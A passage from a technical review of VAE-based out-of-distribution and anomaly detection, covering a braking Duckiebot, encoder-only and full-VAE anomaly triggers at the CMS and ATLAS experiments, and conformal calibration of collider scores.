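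I think the small number of scenes matters more than any of these percentages. Only one test scene was familiar throughout, and repeating each scene 20 times adds little variety. Ramakrishna and colleagues tuned the alarm settings based on the false alarms in trial runs. The calibration images also came from the same eight recordings as the training images, so they may resemble the training data much more than images from a new drive would.

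The second test used nuImages, a set of real driving photographs taken twice a second. The training scenes contained both traffic and pedestrians, and a scene that lacked either one counted as unfamiliar. The detector flagged none of the 30 familiar images and all but the first five of the 70 unfamiliar ones. But the martingale used a window of 30 images, which filled only at the last familiar image, so the test provides very little evidence about false alarms. The cumulative-sum threshold was 10, compared with 100 in the simulator, which suggests that the detector needs tuning for each new setting.

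A change in the scene may also not affect the driving. Cai, Ozdagli and Koutsoukos (2021), in *Detection of Dataset Shifts in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems using Variational Autoencoder*, therefore weight each pixel's reconstruction error by how much that pixel influences the network's estimate of the distance to an obstacle, so a poorly reconstructed building matters less than a poorly reconstructed car. Their VAE has a prior that depends on the estimated distance, but the detector doesn't use the latent divergence as its score.

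### A small robot that brakes for obstacles

Yuhas and colleagues put a detector of the same design on a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot that carries a Raspberry Pi. They trained the β-VAE on 2,350 street photographs, then fine-tuned it on 620 images from the robot's track and calibrated it on another 620. The robot followed its lane using conventional image processing, while the detector checked for obstacles and stopped the motors when its score was high.

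The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs towards an obstacle placed 70 centimetres ahead, and hit the obstacle in the other five. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 73% to 96%. The median stopping distance was 14.5 centimetres.

Slow computation caused the collisions. In every run, including the five that ended in a collision, at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle scored above the threshold. The median time to score an image was evidently 542 milliseconds, although it is written as "542sec" in the paper. At that speed the detector can process about one in 16 of the camera's images. Before each collision, the last two calculations took between 0.62 and 1.33 seconds, so the warning came after the impact. The operating system didn't guarantee when the detector would get processor time, and Yuhas and colleagues recommend a real-time system for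 safety-critical uses.

The experiment had no runs on a clear track, so it doesn't show how often the robot would brake needlessly. The detector scored about seven images per run, and at its threshold about one familiar image in five raises a false alarm. If these alarms were independent, nearly four in five runs on a clear track would end in a false stop. Successive images are not independent, so the real figure may be lower.

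The collider studies give figures for the accuracy lost when the network is compressed to make it faster, but Yuhas and colleagues don't report compressing theirs, so they give no such figure.

### Encoder-only scores at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN produces about 40 million proton collision events per second, far too many to store. CMS, one of its two large general-purpose detectors, first filters them with its level-1 trigger. According to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025), the trigger must reduce the rate to 100,000 events per second and has 3.8 microseconds to decide. The trigger runs on field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits engineers can configure for a particular task. Most trigger rules select events with signatures that physicists expect, such as an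 energetic electron. Events that no rule selects are lost, so an OOD score could save unusual events that nobody thought to look for.

In *Autoencoders on FPGAs for real-time, unsupervised new physics detection at 40 MHz*, Govorkova, Puljak and colleagues (2021) tested the KL score as a way to detect new particles. Their input has 57 numbers describing the momentum and direction of up to four muons, four electrons and ten jets (sprays of particles), plus the momentum missing from the collision. The encoder has layers of 32 and 16 units and three latent dimensions. They trained the model on ordinary collisions and tested it on four hypothetical new particles.

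Leaving out the decoder removes about half of the network's 4,800 weights from the chip. It also avoids random sampling. A standard VAE draws a random latent vector before decoding, so the same event could pass the trigger once and fail the next time, and the chip would have to store random numbers. Computing reconstruction error also requires the chip to hold the input in memory until the output is ready. Feeding the encoder's mean to the decoder would remove the randomness, but the chip would still need the extra memory and layers.

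The KL formula still needs each dimension's variance and its logarithm. Dropping the variance terms leaves the sum of the squared means, Σμⱼ². This removes only 48 weights from the encoder, but it also removes the logarithms, which the chip can't start computing until the last layer has finished. Like the Mahalanobis distance, the shortened score ignores the encoding's variance.

The table compares the KL score with reconstruction error for the same VAE. The detection rates are for a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, which means wrongly flagging about 1,000 ordinary events per month. For the last column, Govorkova and colleagues removed half the connections and reduced numerical precision to 8 bits.

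| New particle | Reconstruction, AUROC | KL, AUROC | KL, detection rate | KL, detection rate after compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leptoquark | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.07% | 0.08% |
| Neutral boson, decaying to four leptons | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5.27% | 3.41% |
| Charged boson, decaying to a tau and a neutrino | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.08% | 0.09% |
| Neutral boson, decaying to two taus | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.11% | 0.08% |

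AUROC is a poor guide at such a strict threshold. The four-lepton and charged-boson signals both have an AUROC of 0.94, but the detection rate is 66 times as high for the four-lepton signal. Compression left every AUROC in the table unchanged but cut the four-lepton detection rate by about a third. The uncompressed trigger enriches the four-lepton signal about 5,000-fold relative to ordinary events, and the other three signals only 70- to 110-fold.

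The KL score nearly matches reconstruction error partly because Govorkova and colleagues chose β to make the two scores comparable on these same signals. With a convolutional network, the KL score was clearly worse, at 0.71 to 0.86 against 0.85 to 0.95 for reconstruction error.

The compressed encoder ran in 80 nanoseconds and used at most 3% of any type of resource on the chip. A compressed ordinary autoencoder of similar size, which also needs its decoder, ran in 130 nanoseconds and used up to 5%.

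### The triggers now in use

CMS runs two anomaly triggers. AXOL1TL applies a VAE to reconstructed objects such as muons and jets, while CICADA works on the raw pattern of energy deposits. The *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) reports that AXOL1TL runs in 50 nanoseconds. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) reports that the two triggers selected more than four billion events in 2024. The events that only they selected made up less than 1% of the level-1 rate, or fewer than 1,000 per second if the total is 100,000. Pairs of muons from the decay of known particles, including the Z boson, stand out clearly in the AXOL1TL sample. This shows that the trigger collects physically sensible events, but not that it is sensitive to new particles.

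AXOL1TL no longer uses a latent score, though earlier versions scored events by the encoder's mean output. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that the fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the squared reconstruction error. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) likewise describes an encoder, a decoder and a full mean-squared error. Vami writes that the trigger evaluates only the encoder, but this probably refers to the version that collected the 2024 data.

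At the same total rate, the fifth version detects more events than the fourth for most simulated signals. It also outperforms a conventional trigger based on the total transverse momentum of jets, while running at a lower rate. The change of score may have helped, but CMS also added a network that extracts features from the event before the VAE processes them. The published comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two changes. It does show that a full VAE can run within the time limit, which weakens the original reason for dropping the decoder.

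ATLAS, the other general-purpose detector, still uses an encoder alone in the first stage of its anomaly trigger, GELATO. A second stage applies a simpler autoencoder to the events that pass. Giacalone reports that the first stage currently passes 1 event per second and the second passes 0.1, with targets of 500 and 10. The review gives no signal efficiencies for GELATO, so its performance can't yet be compared with AXOL1TL's.

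*Chopping and distilling variational autoencoders for real-time anomaly detection* (Cohen, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compares "chopping" off the decoder, which leaves a latent-only score, with distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. Combining the two gave the smallest models, which matched or sometimes exceeded the original VAE's performance.

### Conformal calibration of collider scores

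Araz and Spannowsky (2025), in *Another Fit Bites the Dust*, applied conformal calibration to three VAEs trained only on simulated jets from ordinary quarks and gluons. Their score is a reconstruction error, the sum of squared distances between each particle in the jet and the nearest reconstructed particle of the same type. A latent KL score could have different detection rates.

After calibration with 500 ordinary jets, the share of ordinary jets below the threshold closely followed the intended level for all three networks. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best-documented network detected about 75% of jets from top-quark and Higgs decays that include an electron or muon. These jets are fairly easy to detect because electrons and muons are rare in the training jets. Jets from Higgs bosons decaying to two gluons were the hardest to detect, presumably because the training data also includes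 gluon jets.

A level-1 trigger would need far more than 500 calibration jets. Flagging 5% of 40 million events per second would produce two million per second, 20 times what CMS can accept at that stage. With 500 jets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/501, or about 0.002. A false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 calibration events. Keeping the typical error in that rate near 10% requires about ten million. The calibration events must also be exchangeable with the real collisions, and simulated jets may not be.

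A detector can flag the correct fraction of events overall but still flag some kinds much more often than others. For example, it may flag heavy or energetic jets more often simply because they are rare. CMS dealt with this in an offline search that Vami describes, which also scored jets by a VAE's reconstruction error. A second network set a separate threshold for each value of the two jets' combined mass, so that the selection wouldn't distort the mass spectrum. The search looked for a narrow peak among the most anomalous 1% of events. The largest excess with the VAE was 2.3 standard deviations, and none of the five methods used found one above three.
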